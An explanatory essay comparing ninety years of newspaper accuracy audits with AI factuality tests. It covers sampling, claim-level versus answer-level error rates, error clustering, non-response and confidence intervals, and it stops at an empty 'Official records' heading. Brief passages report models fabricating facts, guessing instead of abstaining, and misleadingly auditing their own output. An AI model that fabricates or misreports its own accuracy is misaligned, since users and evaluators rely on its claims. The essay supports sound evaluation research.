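# What newspaper accuracy audits teach about measuring factual error in AI

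## How newspaper accuracy audits and AI factuality tests work

In a newspaper accuracy audit, researchers take a sample of published stories, send each one to a person named in it, and ask that person what is wrong with it. Mitchell Charnley, a journalism professor at the University of Minnesota, published the first in 1936. Other researchers have repeated his method many times since, mostly in the United States, and the people they asked have usually claimed errors in between 40 and 60 percent of the stories.

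A factuality evaluation measures how often an artificial intelligence (AI) model's statements are true, or at least supported by some body of evidence. These evaluations test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which write fluently whether or not their statements are accurate. A statement that a model makes up is usually called a hallucination.

Anyone designing a newspaper accuracy audit or an AI factuality test has to decide which texts to examine, who or what will judge them (the checker), which faults count as errors, and how to calculate an error rate. Newspaper researchers started making these decisions ninety years ago, but the two fields seem to have had little contact. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) comes closest to connecting them. It tested AI tools on a reporting task and applied journalism's rule that every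 claim needs a source to their output. Most other parallels between audits and AI tests are inferences from how the two procedures work.

### An audit from clipping to count

In the largest audit, which illustrates the routine well, Scott Maier of the University of Oregon and Philip Meyer surveyed 22 newspapers in 20 American markets over two years. The Knight Foundation funded the work as part of a wider study of newspaper quality and profits, and the researchers chose markets where the foundation already had survey data on how much people trusted their local paper. Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007) describes the procedure in some detail.

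The researchers first clipped every locally produced story with a reporter's byline from the front, metro, business and lifestyle sections until they had 400. They left out sports, columns, reviews and editorials, so the sample contained the paper's own news reporting and very little opinion.

To check each story, the team then chose the first person in the article who had first-hand knowledge of the event, as a witness or participant. Audit researchers call this person the news source. The rule is crude, but it prevents researchers from picking the friendliest or angriest source. The team looked up addresses with web search engines and followed up by telephone or email when an address was missing or wrong. They mailed nothing until they had collected all 400 stories, because reporters who heard about the audit might have started to write more carefully.

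The source filled in a four-page questionnaire about the story. Most of it was a checklist of error types, and the source rated the severity of each error on a seven-point scale. Sources who had found an error but not sought a correction also answered an open question about why they had not contacted the paper.

Many people ignore a questionnaire the first time, so the researchers followed up. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) describes an email invitation, a reminder postcard and three mailings of the questionnaire to those who had not answered. Across the 14 newspapers that Maier analysed for his own article, this procedure brought responses for 3,287 of 4,800 stories, or 68 percent.

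Audits usually report the share of stories with an error and the average number of errors per story. Suppose ten questionnaires come back, five with no claimed errors and the other five with 1, 1, 1, 2 and 4. The share of stories with an error is 50 percent, and the average is nine errors divided by ten stories, or 0.9. Both figures exclude stories whose sources never reply. Auditors don't count correct statements, so an audit can't show what share of a newspaper's facts are wrong.

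All of these are errors claimed by sources. In the basic procedure, no third party checks whether the source is right, and when one researcher asked reporters about the claims, they disputed most of them. Counting printed corrections would be much easier, but it would badly undercount errors, since papers corrected only about 2 percent of the flawed stories that Maier later followed up.

### Objective and subjective errors

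By the early 1980s the checklist had grown to fourteen items. *Source Control and Evaluation of Newspaper Inaccuracies* (Tillinghast, 1982) lists omissions, underemphasis, overemphasis, misquotes, faulty headlines, spellings, names, ages, other numbers, titles, addresses, other locations, times, and dates. Researchers sort these items into two groups.

An objective error is a mistake in a checkable fact, such as a name, date or number. Among the stories Tillinghast collected in San Jose, California, one dated a 1953 strike to 1945, and another reported a $2.5 million loss as $250,000. In both cases the reporter agreed that the paper was wrong.

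A subjective error is a fault of judgement, such as an omission, a wrong emphasis or a quotation out of context, and a story can contain one even if every fact in it is correct. One of Tillinghast's sources, a judge who had forced a city to drop its ban on certain fireworks, accepted that the article was factually accurate and the quotations correct, but objected that it made the judge seem insensitive to the fire hazard. Tillinghast likens the distinction between objective and subjective errors to the one between what a word denotes and what it connotes. Unlike a wrong date, which conflicts with the facts, a wrong emphasis is an error only in someone's opinion, and in an audit that opinion is the source's.

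Researchers have disagreed about whether misquotes and faulty headlines are objective or subjective errors. According to Tillinghast's *Newspaper Errors* (1982), Fred Berry classed misquotes as objective and faulty headlines as subjective, while William Blankenburg thought neither fitted easily into either class. Tillinghast moved misquotes to the subjective class after reading the actual complaints and finding that most were about judgement. Maier, and later the Swiss and Italian team, counted both as factual. In Maier's American sample, these were the two most frequent errors he counted as factual, with sources reporting a misquotation in 21 percent of stories and a wrong headline in nearly 15 percent. Applying Tillinghast's list to the same questionnaires would probably have produced a lower rate of objective error.

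### The audits since 1936

Charnley had worked for a newspaper and edited a magazine before he became an academic. In *Accuracy in Journalism*, Porlezza (2019) says Charnley wanted evidence to counter the common complaint that "the newspaper is always wrong". He clipped 1,000 items from the three dailies and mailed them to people named in them. The sources found errors in 46 percent of the stories they returned, most often errors of meaning, followed by wrong names and titles. His questionnaire covered both objective and subjective errors, though researchers didn't formally separate the two until three decades later. It asked whether the paper had misspelled the source's name and whether it had taken the source's comments out of context (Poynter, 2012).

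Charles Brown next tried the method nearly thirty years later, on 200 articles from 42 weekly papers in Oklahoma. He found errors in 41 percent of them, the lowest figure in the American series, and Porlezza suggests that weeklies did better because they have more time to work on a story. Berry followed in 1967 with a study of three dailies in the San Francisco Bay Area, which introduced the distinction between objective and subjective errors. Blankenburg studied one paper in rural Oregon and one in suburban California and found errors in 60 percent of stories. Sources who knew the reporter personally were less critical, an early sign that an audit's results depend partly on who does the checking.

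Hal Marshall began his study of two competing Tucson papers in his master's thesis, *Newspaper Accuracy* (1975). The errors that sources perceived in one paper tended to appear in the other too. Tillinghast spent four weeks of 1980 in the newsroom shared by the *San Jose Mercury* and the *San Jose News*, and mailed nearly all of their bylined local stories to the main source in each. He then took the sources' complaints to the 47 reporters who had written the stories, a step most earlier researchers had skipped. Interest in accuracy audits faded in the late 1980s. Maier revived the method with a study in 1999, and later conducted a much larger survey with Meyer.

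Maier collected the American results in a table, which the journalist Jonathan Stray reproduces:

| Researcher | Year | Stories with an error | Errors per story | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charnley | 1936 | 46% | 0.77 | 591 |
| Brown | 1965 | 41% | 0.86 | 143 |
| Berry | 1967 | 54% | 1.52 | 270 |
| Blankenburg | 1968 | 60% | 1.17 | 332 |
| Marshall | 1974 | 52% | 1.12 | 267 |
| Tillinghast | 1980 | 47% | 0.91 | 270 |
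| Maier | 1999 | 55% | 1.13 | 286 |
| Maier and Meyer | 2005 | 61% | 1.36 | 3,287 |

Some of the years are when the fieldwork was done, not when the study was published (Blankenburg published in 1970, Marshall in 1977, Tillinghast in 1982), which is why dates differ between accounts. The story counts include only stories whose sources replied, so they are smaller than the original samples. Charnley mailed 1,000 stories and Brown mailed 200.

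Audits can rank differently on the two error measures. Berry's sources claimed the most errors per story, but Blankenburg's found fault with a larger share of the stories. Berry's flawed stories had about 2.8 errors each and Blankenburg's just under two, so the errors claimed in the Bay Area were concentrated in a smaller share of stories.

Stray thinks the error rate has held about steady for seven decades. European Journalism Observatory's *More errors in US newspapers* (2006) concluded that American journalists had become more prone to error, based on the rise from 46 percent at the top of the table to 61 percent at the bottom. The rows in between fit Stray's view better, since the figure had already reached 60 percent in 1968 and was back at 47 percent in 1980. Most of these researchers also looked at only one, two or three papers, never the same ones, so a good part of the movement may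 come from the choice of newspaper.

### Where 61, 48 and 59 percent come from

People mix up three figures from the Maier and Meyer survey. In 14 of the papers surveyed, sources claimed at least one error of either type in 61 percent of stories, and an objective error in 48 percent. *Getting the Facts Straight in a Digital Era* (Porlezza and Russ-Mohl, 2012) makes the same distinction, reporting that nearly half of stories had a factual error and that the rate rises to 61 percent when subjective errors are included. Sources claimed subjective errors in 46.5 percent of stories. Given the overlap between these figures, they must have claimed both types of error in about a third of all stories.

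The 59 percent figure covers all 22 papers and, again, errors of either type. Maier uses it in his account of the survey in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, and Meyer uses it in his book *The Vanishing Newspaper*, according to the AJR review of the book. Maier and Meyer worked from the same set of questionnaires but classified the errors somewhat differently, so their rates would not match exactly even for the same papers.

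Careful writers have misreported these figures. The European Journalism Observatory described the 61 percent as factual inaccuracies, which overstates the factual error rate by 13 points. Stray explains the 61 and 48 percent figures clearly, but his article opens with "59% of 4,800 stories across 14 metro newspapers", which combines the rate for one group of papers with the size of another. WNYC Studios' *Newspaper Errors* also gives a figure of 59 percent, but it comes from an unrelated survey of the Raleigh *News & Observer*'s stories from early 1999.

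The researchers probably drew 400 stories per market. The fourteen papers covered twelve markets, because Detroit and Philadelphia each had two papers in the group, and 400 stories from each market makes the total of 4,800. Drawing 400 from each paper would have made 5,600.

### The method outside the United States

Until about 2008, hardly anyone had run a full audit of this kind in Europe. An Irish team surveyed sources from 14 newspapers in 2009 and, in a separate fact-check of 54 items, found no errors in 25. Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl followed the American design most closely. They studied Switzerland and Italy, doing their fieldwork between May and December 2008 and publishing in 2012.

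Porlezza and colleagues chose five regional dailies in each country and took 200 signed articles from each paper, again from the front page and the local, business and culture or lifestyle sections, excluding agency copy. They sent no source more than one story. The six-page questionnaire kept the factual categories from Charnley's work and the subjective ones from Berry's. In Switzerland, it went out mostly by email. The largest change in method was that, for lack of time, they sent only one reminder.

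Sources replied about 504 of the 1,000 Swiss articles. In Italy, only about 5 percent of sources in Sicily replied, so the researchers replaced a second southern paper with a northern one, but they still received only 154 replies out of 1,000. They call the Italian results exploratory, which seems right, because 85 percent of sources didn't reply and we can't know whether those who did were the ones with a grievance.

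Swiss sources claimed factual errors in 60 percent of stories and Italian sources in 52 percent, compared with 48 percent in the United States. The Swiss figure excludes subjective errors, so the comparable American figure is Maier's 48 percent, not his 61 percent, which includes them. (Porlezza's later summary table lists the 60 and 61 in the same column, which makes them look equivalent.) The study does not conclude that Swiss papers are less accurate. Swiss sources rated their errors as milder, 2.5 on the seven-point scale against 2.8 in the United States, and may have been more willing to report small mistakes.

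Porlezza's 2019 history of the field lists no source survey later than this one. The evidence on newspaper accuracy from people in the stories therefore dates mostly from before 2010, and all of it from before newsrooms used language models.

### Four designs for testing an AI model

In the simplest AI factuality test, researchers write short questions that each have one correct answer, put them to the model and mark the replies by hand or with a program. For *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), researchers put 150 questions a day about fresh news to each of six chatbots for 14 days. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1 percent were right. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a summary of the same work, gives 95.6 percent for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and an average of 79.3 percent on questions from the Hindi news service. A model may also decline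 to answer or say that it does not know, which researchers call abstention. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns none, random guessing on a question with four options earns a quarter of a point on average, so it scores better than abstaining. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports that OpenAI researchers blame this kind of scoring for encouraging models to guess rather than abstain.

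Most requests to a chatbot need more than a one-line answer, and an answer several paragraphs long may be right in twenty places and wrong in two. Researchers therefore split the answer into separate claims, check each one and report the share that hold up. The newspaper figures show how much the choice of unit matters. If a story contained 100 checkable facts and errors occurred independently, an error in about one fact in 150 would be enough for 48 percent of stories to have at least one error. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) uses a variant of the splitting method. The researchers gave a model three facts about a user and asked it to write something personal for them. The same model then listed every claim it had made about the user and labeled each one as grounded in the three facts, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. This is like asking a reporter to audit their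 own story, and according to the paper's subtitle, such self-monitoring misleads. Usually someone or something else checks the claims, often a second AI model acting as an automated judge.

A third test design gives a model a set of documents and checks whether they support its answers. Hagar and colleagues assembled 300 documents on the legal and political fight over TikTok in the United States and put reporting-style questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool for working with one's own documents. They varied how specific the questions were and how many documents the tools had, then went through the output sentence by sentence and recorded the type and severity of each hallucination. This method is close to a newspaper checklist, and like an audit, the study reported the share of outputs with at least one hallucination. That share was 30 percent overall, about 40 percent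 for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. The tools mostly added descriptions of sources that the documents did not support, or turned one person's opinion into a general statement, rather than inventing names or numbers. An audit researcher would probably classify many of these as subjective errors. Because this kind of test checks answers only against the documents, an answer that faithfully repeats a document's mistake passes.

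In the fourth design, people judge each chatbot answer to an ordinary question as a whole. In the best-known study of this kind, journalists from 22 public broadcasters, including the BBC in Britain and NPR in the United States, reviewed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the assistant separated fact from opinion, and whether it editorialised. DW, one of the participants, reports that 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major factual errors. Readers who see only the 45 percent figure may mistake it for a rate of factual error, as people have done with Maier's 61 percent.

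## Drawing the sample and choosing what to count

The same set of marked answers can give two very different error rates, depending on whether the researcher counts claims or whole answers. If each claim is wrong with probability p, and errors occur independently, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 30 claims per answer, 26 percent of answers contain an error if the error rate per claim is 1 percent, and 45 percent do if it is 2 percent.

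| Share of claims that are wrong | Answers with an error: 5 claims each | 30 claims each | 100 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 79% | 99% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card*, the safety document published with that model in April 2026, reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct than its predecessor's, but that responses with an error became only 3 percent rarer because the new model made more claims per response. The wording leaves some doubt about what changed by 23 percent. If the error rate per claim fell by that much, say from 2 to 1.54 percent, responses would only have to grow from 30 claims to 37 or 38 for the share containing an error to fall by just 3 percent.

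Two systems can also have the same error rate per answer but very different error rates per claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that search a body of law and pass what they find to a language model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each system answered 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. One system built on GPT-4 and one built on GPT-5 each made at least one unsupported claim in 30 answers, or 20.1 percent. But the GPT-5 system made about 18 claims per answer, compared with about 7 for the GPT-4 system, and its error rate per claim was 1.5 percent, compared with 3 percent.

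The claim rate matters to someone who takes a single date from an answer, while the answer rate matters to someone who forwards the whole answer to a client. A model can improve either rate without becoming more reliable, by padding its answers with safe claims or by saying very little. *HalluHard* (2026), a test built from multi-turn conversations, handles differences in length by checking a fixed number of randomly chosen claims from each response. For code, it grades the whole response instead, because a function that looks invented may be defined elsewhere in the conversation.

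### Errors come in clusters

The table above assumes that errors are independent, which the newspaper audits let us check. If errors fell on stories at random, the number per story would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and the share of stories with no error would be e to the power of minus the average. Maier and Meyer's sources claimed an average of 1.36 errors per story. At that rate, 74 percent of stories would contain an error, but the sources found errors in 61 percent. In all eight American audits that Stray tabulates, the share of stories with errors is lower than predicted, by between 8 percentage points (Charnley) and 24 (Berry).

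The AI studies mostly show the same clustering. Hagar and colleagues found that faulty responses averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. That makes about 31 hallucinations in 40 responses. Only 12 responses (30 percent) had any, whereas random scatter would have put them in 54 percent. The GPT-5 legal system made 51 unsupported claims in its 149 answers. These appeared in 20 percent of answers, compared with the 29 percent expected from random scatter. But the GPT-4 system's 33 unsupported claims were spread almost exactly as expected by chance, so researchers have to measure clustering in each system rather than assume it.

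Newspaper errors probably cluster in certain stories for several reasons. Some stories are longer or harder than others and contain more errors. A single misunderstanding can produce a wrong number and then a wrong headline. Maier's questionnaire had separate boxes for "misquoted" and "quotes distorted", so a source annoyed by one sentence could tick both. Some of the clustering may also come from the sources who check the stories, because some are stricter than others.

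Because errors cluster, nobody can safely calculate the share of responses containing an error from the share of claims that are wrong. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering GPT-5 and three other models, gives both figures. For the older model o3, 12.7 percent of claims were wrong, 22 percent of responses had at least one major wrong claim, and the average response had 7.7 correct claims. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 70 percent of responses would contain one. Clustering probably explains some of the gap between 70 and 22 percent, and some exists because the response figure counts only major errors. Readers could separate the two effects if OpenAI had published how many responses had no errors, one error, two errors and so on, as Das and colleagues did.

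### Length and subject

Longer stories give a reporter more chances to be wrong. In San Jose, Tillinghast found that sources claimed errors in 40 percent of stories under 10 column inches and 63 percent of those over 20. The difference probably doesn't mean that reporters were less careful with long stories. If a story has a 40 percent chance of containing an error, one twice as long, written with equal care, has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.6²), and every story in the long group was more than twice as long as every story in the short group. This is only a rough check, because it again assumes that errors are independent.

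Some AI tests have the reverse problem and reward length. HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions, gives credit for each checklist item an answer covers, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI now deducts about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Of the five models compared in the GPT-5.5 card, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the adjustment (64.2) and the lowest after it (50.9), because its answers averaged 4,222 characters.

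Error rates also vary by subject, but not in a consistent direction. In the older studies Tillinghast summarises, general news had 0.75 to 1.5 errors per story, and specialised stories such as science had 2.16 to 6.2. He found the opposite in San Jose, where sources claimed errors in 32 percent of specialty stories, 40 percent of police and court stories, 58 percent of government stories and nearly 63 percent of general news. He suggests that reporters and sources see events more similarly when the subject is narrow and well defined, which makes misunderstanding less likely. It may also matter that most of his specialty stories were about education and transportation, not science.

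A paper's mix of subjects can therefore change its error rate even if its reporters are just as careful as before. General and local government news made up 61 percent of staff stories at the morning *Mercury* and 39 percent at the afternoon *News*. Applying the San Jose error rates for each subject to each paper's mix gives an expected 51 percent of stories with errors at the *Mercury* and 46 percent at the *News*, a difference due entirely to subject mix.

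In the legal AI study, the search method determined whether experts' or citizens' questions produced more unsupported claims. The system used a small model, Llama3-8B, to answer questions about a national civil code. With keyword search, it made unsupported claims in 26 percent of answers to legal experts' questions and 80 percent of answers to ordinary citizens' questions. With a search method that matches meaning, the rates were 36 percent for experts' questions and 23 percent for citizens'. There were only 35 citizen questions, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. For both newspapers and AI models, there seems to be no fixed ranking of subjects by difficulty that a researcher could use to adjust one study's error rate to match another's.

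### Questions from real users and questions that models fail

Newspaper auditors sampled what the paper had printed. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a random sample of real conversations, which usually only the company that runs the chatbot can access. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of GPT-5.2 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, in which an AI model with web access looked for factual errors. With web browsing turned on, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1 percent in each of five fields, including law, finance and current events.

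For GPT-5.5, and again in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used conversations that users had flagged as containing a factual error. The Astra card says error rates on these conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use and warns against reading them as production rates. The newspaper equivalent would be auditing only stories that readers had complained about. A graph combining the December 2025 and September 2026 results would mostly show the change of sample.

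Testing on flagged conversations also favours new models. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, points out that a test built from an older model's failures should give any new model a small edge. Suppose two models are equally accurate, each wrong on 10 percent of questions, but mostly different ones. On the questions the old model failed, the new one will be wrong perhaps 10 percent of the time, while the old one, run again, will repeat many of its mistakes, so the new model will look much more accurate. OpenAI's second measure for Astra, how often it reproduces the exact error the user flagged, probably favours new models even more.

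Still, hard questions are useful because rare errors take large samples to study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, a researcher needs about 4,700 questions per model. Detecting a fall from 40 to 20 percent takes about 80 questions. Hard questions can therefore show whether a model has improved with a much smaller sample, but they don't measure how often it is wrong in ordinary use. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports a larger share of unsupported claims on TruthfulQA, whose writers designed its questions to mislead models, than on the ordinary trivia questions of TriviaQA.

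Another approach is to take recent conversations with the current model, remove personal details, replace the last reply with one from the new model, and label the results automatically. OpenAI does this to estimate how often a model will break its content rules or deceive users. It reports that users' requests change over time, the original context is hard to rebuild, and the estimates sometimes differ from real traffic even when the model is the same. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than its predecessor, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details caused some of the apparent fabrications.

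A sample of expert-written questions doesn't remove the difficulty. Das and colleagues repeated their test with 142 questions drafted by an outside legal expert and concluded that the main trends held, but they didn't hold for GPT-5 with keyword search. On the civil code, that system had been the best of the eight, with unsupported claims in 8.3 percent of answers. On the expert's questions, the rate was 33.8 percent, level with one of the Llama systems. The expert wrote many more questions with a false assumption built in, but that can't fully explain the increase, because the system's rate on general research questions also rose, from 10 to 31 percent.

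### Questionnaires that never come back

However well researchers draw a sample, they only learn about the part of it that replies. They can still calculate the lowest and highest possible rates of claimed errors for the whole sample by assuming first that none of the sources who did not reply would have claimed an error, and then that all of them would have. In the American study, 68 percent of sources replied and 48.2 percent of those claimed an objective error, so the rate for the whole sample would be at least 33 percent. Adding the 32 percent who did not reply gives a maximum of 65 percent. The same calculation works for the European data of Porlezza and colleagues.

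| Country | Sources who replied | Objective error claimed, among replies | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 68% | 48.2% | 33% | 65% |
| Switzerland | 50% | 60% | 30% | 80% |
| Italy | 15% | 51.9% | 8% | 93% |

The American range lies entirely inside the Swiss one, so non-response alone could explain the 12-point difference between the two countries. The Italian range is so wide that it excludes almost no values.

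These are extremes, and the true rates are probably nearer the reported figures. A milder assumption is that sources who didn't reply would have claimed errors half as often as those who did, perhaps because people with a complaint are more willing to answer. That would lower the American rate from 48 to 41 percent and the Italian rate from 52 to 30. A larger sample wouldn't help, because with 3,287 replies the margin of error from random sampling is already under 2 points, while the worst-case range extends about 16 points either way. The extra mailings in the American study raised the response rate, which probably improved its estimate more than another thousand stories would have.

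AI tests lose data too, because a program may fail to extract the answer from a reply or the checker may be unable to decide. Suppose a test has 400 questions, 20 replies are unreadable, and 40 of the other 380 are wrong. Dropping the unreadable replies gives an error rate of 10.5 percent, but the rate for all 400 could be from 10 to 15 percent. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the judges marked 5,540 of 85,022 claims as hallucinated and could not verify another 2,189, so between 6.5 and 9.1 percent were wrong. That range is narrow enough to be useful and takes one line to report. Abstentions also leave gaps, and their rate can vary widely between models. In one test described in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, one model declined 52 percent of the questions and another declined 1 percent.

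### What 400 answers can show

Suppose a researcher marks 400 answers, each to a different question, and finds 40 of them, or 10 percent, wrong. The standard error of that rate is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 / 400, or 1.5 percentage points. The margin of error is 1.96 standard errors, or 2.9 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.1 to 12.9 percent. If the researcher repeated the test many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. If half the answers were wrong, the margin would be 4.9 points. Halving either margin would take 1,600 answers.

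This formula works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that with 100 questions the 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the formula gives a margin of zero, which implies that the model never errs. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval. For no errors in 20 answers, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16 percent. For 40 errors in 400 answers, it runs from 7.4 to 13.3 percent, and at that size the choice of method hardly matters. The choice matters a good deal for Hagar and colleagues' comparison of tools, in which NotebookLM hallucinated in 2 of 15 responses and ChatGPT in 6 of 15. The Wilson intervals are 4 to 38 percent for NotebookLM and 20 to 64 percent for ChatGPT.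 NotebookLM may well be more reliable, but 30 responses are too few to establish that.

Newspaper audits are subject to the same sampling error. Stray proposed that a newsroom publishing 1,000 stories a month check 60 of them, and put the 95 percent margin of error at about 10 points for one month and 6 for three. The standard formula gives margins nearer 12 and 7; his figures fit a 90 percent interval. In Maier's survey of fourteen papers, the rate of objective errors ranged from 42 percent at the best paper to 57 percent at the worst. With about 235 replies per paper, fourteen equally accurate papers would typically show a spread of about 11 points by chance, so most of the differences between papers in the survey may be noise.

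Counting claims instead of answers adds less data than it appears to, because claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. If the 400 answers have 30 claims each and 2 percent of the 12,000 claims are wrong, the simple formula, which treats the claims as independent, gives a margin of only 0.25 points. The usual remedy, which *GYROval* (2026) sets out for language model tests, is the statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the number of claims per answer and ρ (rho) measures how alike they are, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if every answer is wholly right or wholly wrong. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 3.9, so the 12,000 claims give as much information as about 3,100 independent ones and the margin doubles to 0.5 points. The legal study's GPT-5 system had a ρ of roughly 0.05, judging by how its errors were spread over its answers, which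 would make the margin 0.4 points.

Whole answers can also cluster, for instance when several questions concern the same document. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of 400 texts, 90 percent of them correctly classified, with ρ at 0.1. The margin of error is 4.3 points if the texts come in groups of 10 and 9.3 points if they come in groups of 50. So a researcher learns much less from 400 answers about eight news events than from 400 answers about 400 events.

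Repeated runs are an extreme case of clustering. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, researchers often ask each question several times. Asking 400 questions ten times each produces 4,000 answers, but the sample still contains only 400 questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats each score as the question's own average plus random noise, and repetition reduces only the noise. If the model gets the same verdict on a question every time, the repeats add nothing, and a standard error that treats the 4,000 answers as independent is too small by a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the ones usually published. OpenAI acknowledges a related weakness in the GPT-5.2 card, where the intervals for some capability tests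 reflect variation between attempts but not all of the variation between problems.

The remedy is to average the runs for each question and treat the question as the unit. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break European law, ran each of 600 requests ten times and averaged the results. Because the requests were variations on 60 originals, it also treated each original and its variations as one cluster. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, so 60 is only just enough. With fewer than 50, even confidence intervals corrected for clustering tend to be too narrow.

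Repeated runs also let a company choose its best result. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra that scores "are the maximum at any effort". The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Higher effort may improve accuracy, but if five settings all had a true error rate of 10 percent and each were tested on a separate set of 400 questions, the lowest measured rate would still average about 8.3 percent.

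Comparing two models is easier if both answer the same questions, because the researcher can compare their answers question by question. Newspaper auditors could never do this, since no two papers print the same stories. Suppose model A gets 40 of 400 questions wrong and model B gets 52 wrong. If the researcher treats these as separate samples, the 3-point difference has a margin of error of 4.4 points and could easily be chance. But suppose both models got the same 32 questions wrong, B alone missed another 20, and A alone missed another 8. Comparing the models question by question then reduces the margin to 2.6 points, and A is probably the more accurate model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to larger groups of models.

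## Choosing who or what decides that a statement is wrong

The margins of error above don't account for mistakes by the checker. A checker can mark a correct statement as wrong (a false flag) or pass a wrong one (a missed error), and a larger sample doesn't cancel out either mistake. A checker that wrongly flags 5 percent of correct statements will report an error rate of about 5 percent for a model that is never wrong, whether it checks 400 statements or 40,000.

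The choice also determines what "accurate" means. Porlezza takes three meanings from the media scholar Denis McQuail: a report can match independent records, agree with itself and with other reports, or match what the people involved perceived. Newspaper auditors mostly asked the people involved, while AI researchers have mostly used records of some kind. An audit and an AI test can therefore both report an "error rate" but measure different things.

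### People in the story

News sources know things that nobody else can easily look up, and they are most dependable about facts that concern them personally. Tillinghast printed 18 objective errors alleged by sources in San Jose, along with the reporters' responses. Eleven concerned facts about the source or facts the source had supplied, such as "Jiminez" printed for Jimenez, and the reporters conceded ten of them. They conceded only two of the other seven. In one disputed case, the paper had reported a 318-vote victory and the source said the margin was 480. The reporters said such figures had been right when they collected them, so the source may have been comparing the story with a later count. The difference in concessions is large, although Tillinghast chose which examples to print and a reporter's agreement doesn't prove that the story was wrong.

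Expertise helps in the same way. The paper quoted a fire captain as saying that bottle rockets were the major cause of fires in the area. The captain had meant only fires caused by illegal fireworks, but an outsider would have had no reason to doubt the quote.

First-hand knowledge doesn't always settle whether a statement is wrong. A shopkeeper told Tillinghast that the paper had misreported a robbery, and that the robber had used a knife, then an axe, and only then a hammer. The reporter replied that the shopkeeper had been shaken at the time and had later forgotten the original account. Both had first-hand knowledge of the interview, but without a recording no one could tell which of them remembered it correctly.

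Sources also have a stake in the story. One San Jose article said that a school principal had asked for a transfer. A supporter of the principal called this an error because the school board had applied pressure. The principal later read another story with the same information and did not object. Whether the audit counted an error therefore depended on which of two well-informed people received the questionnaire. Sources can also be too lenient. Blankenburg found that they go easier on reporters they know, and Porlezza describes interviews by a researcher named Palmer that suggest people in the news often care more about being in the news than about accuracy.

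A source may also have caused the error. Porlezza and colleagues asked sources what had caused the errors they found. American sources blamed the reporter's lack of understanding in 26 percent of flawed stories and misinformation from a source in 0.9 percent. The Swiss figures were 27 and 1.7 percent. Yet the same article cites Alexandra Breiden's 2002 study of how German news agencies used press releases, which found that most factual errors were already in the releases. The two studies looked at different kinds of news, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a source who gave a reporter a wrong number and still believes it won't recognize it as an error in the story.

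Tillinghast cites an earlier report of his own research in which sources claimed errors in 42 percent of stories that relied on one source and 52 percent of those that used several. Single-source stories may really be more accurate, but asking sources to judge them can also make them look more accurate. A story that accurately reports one person's account will pass when that person checks it, even if the account is false, while a story with several sources will usually include something that one of them disputes. Stories with several sources may also be longer, which by itself would produce more complaints. Chance may have contributed too. Tillinghast calls the difference significant, but if the figures come from the 270 or so San Jose stories, divided about equally between the two types, the 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 12 points.

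A study of television news shows how much a source's judgment of a story depends on what they can compare it with. Gary Hanson and Stan Wearden of Kent State University randomly chose 100 people whom five Cleveland stations had interviewed, and sent them tapes of the stories. Of these, 85 replied, according to NewsLab, which published the results. No more than 2 percent reported any one kind of mistake with a name, and nobody reported a wrong age, address or location. But 34 percent said the story left out important information, and 41 percent called their interview incomplete. Interviewees remember the whole conversation, so they can catch a misleading cut that no viewer would notice. They may also object to ordinary editing, since stations rarely broadcast an interview in full.

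Sources check stories without pay, which let Maier and Meyer obtain verdicts on thousands of them. But finding sources, writing to them and waiting for replies takes time and money, and Stray considers the existing audits too slow and costly for a newsroom that wants to track its own accuracy. He still thinks sources are good at catching basic factual errors, despite their agendas.

### Official records

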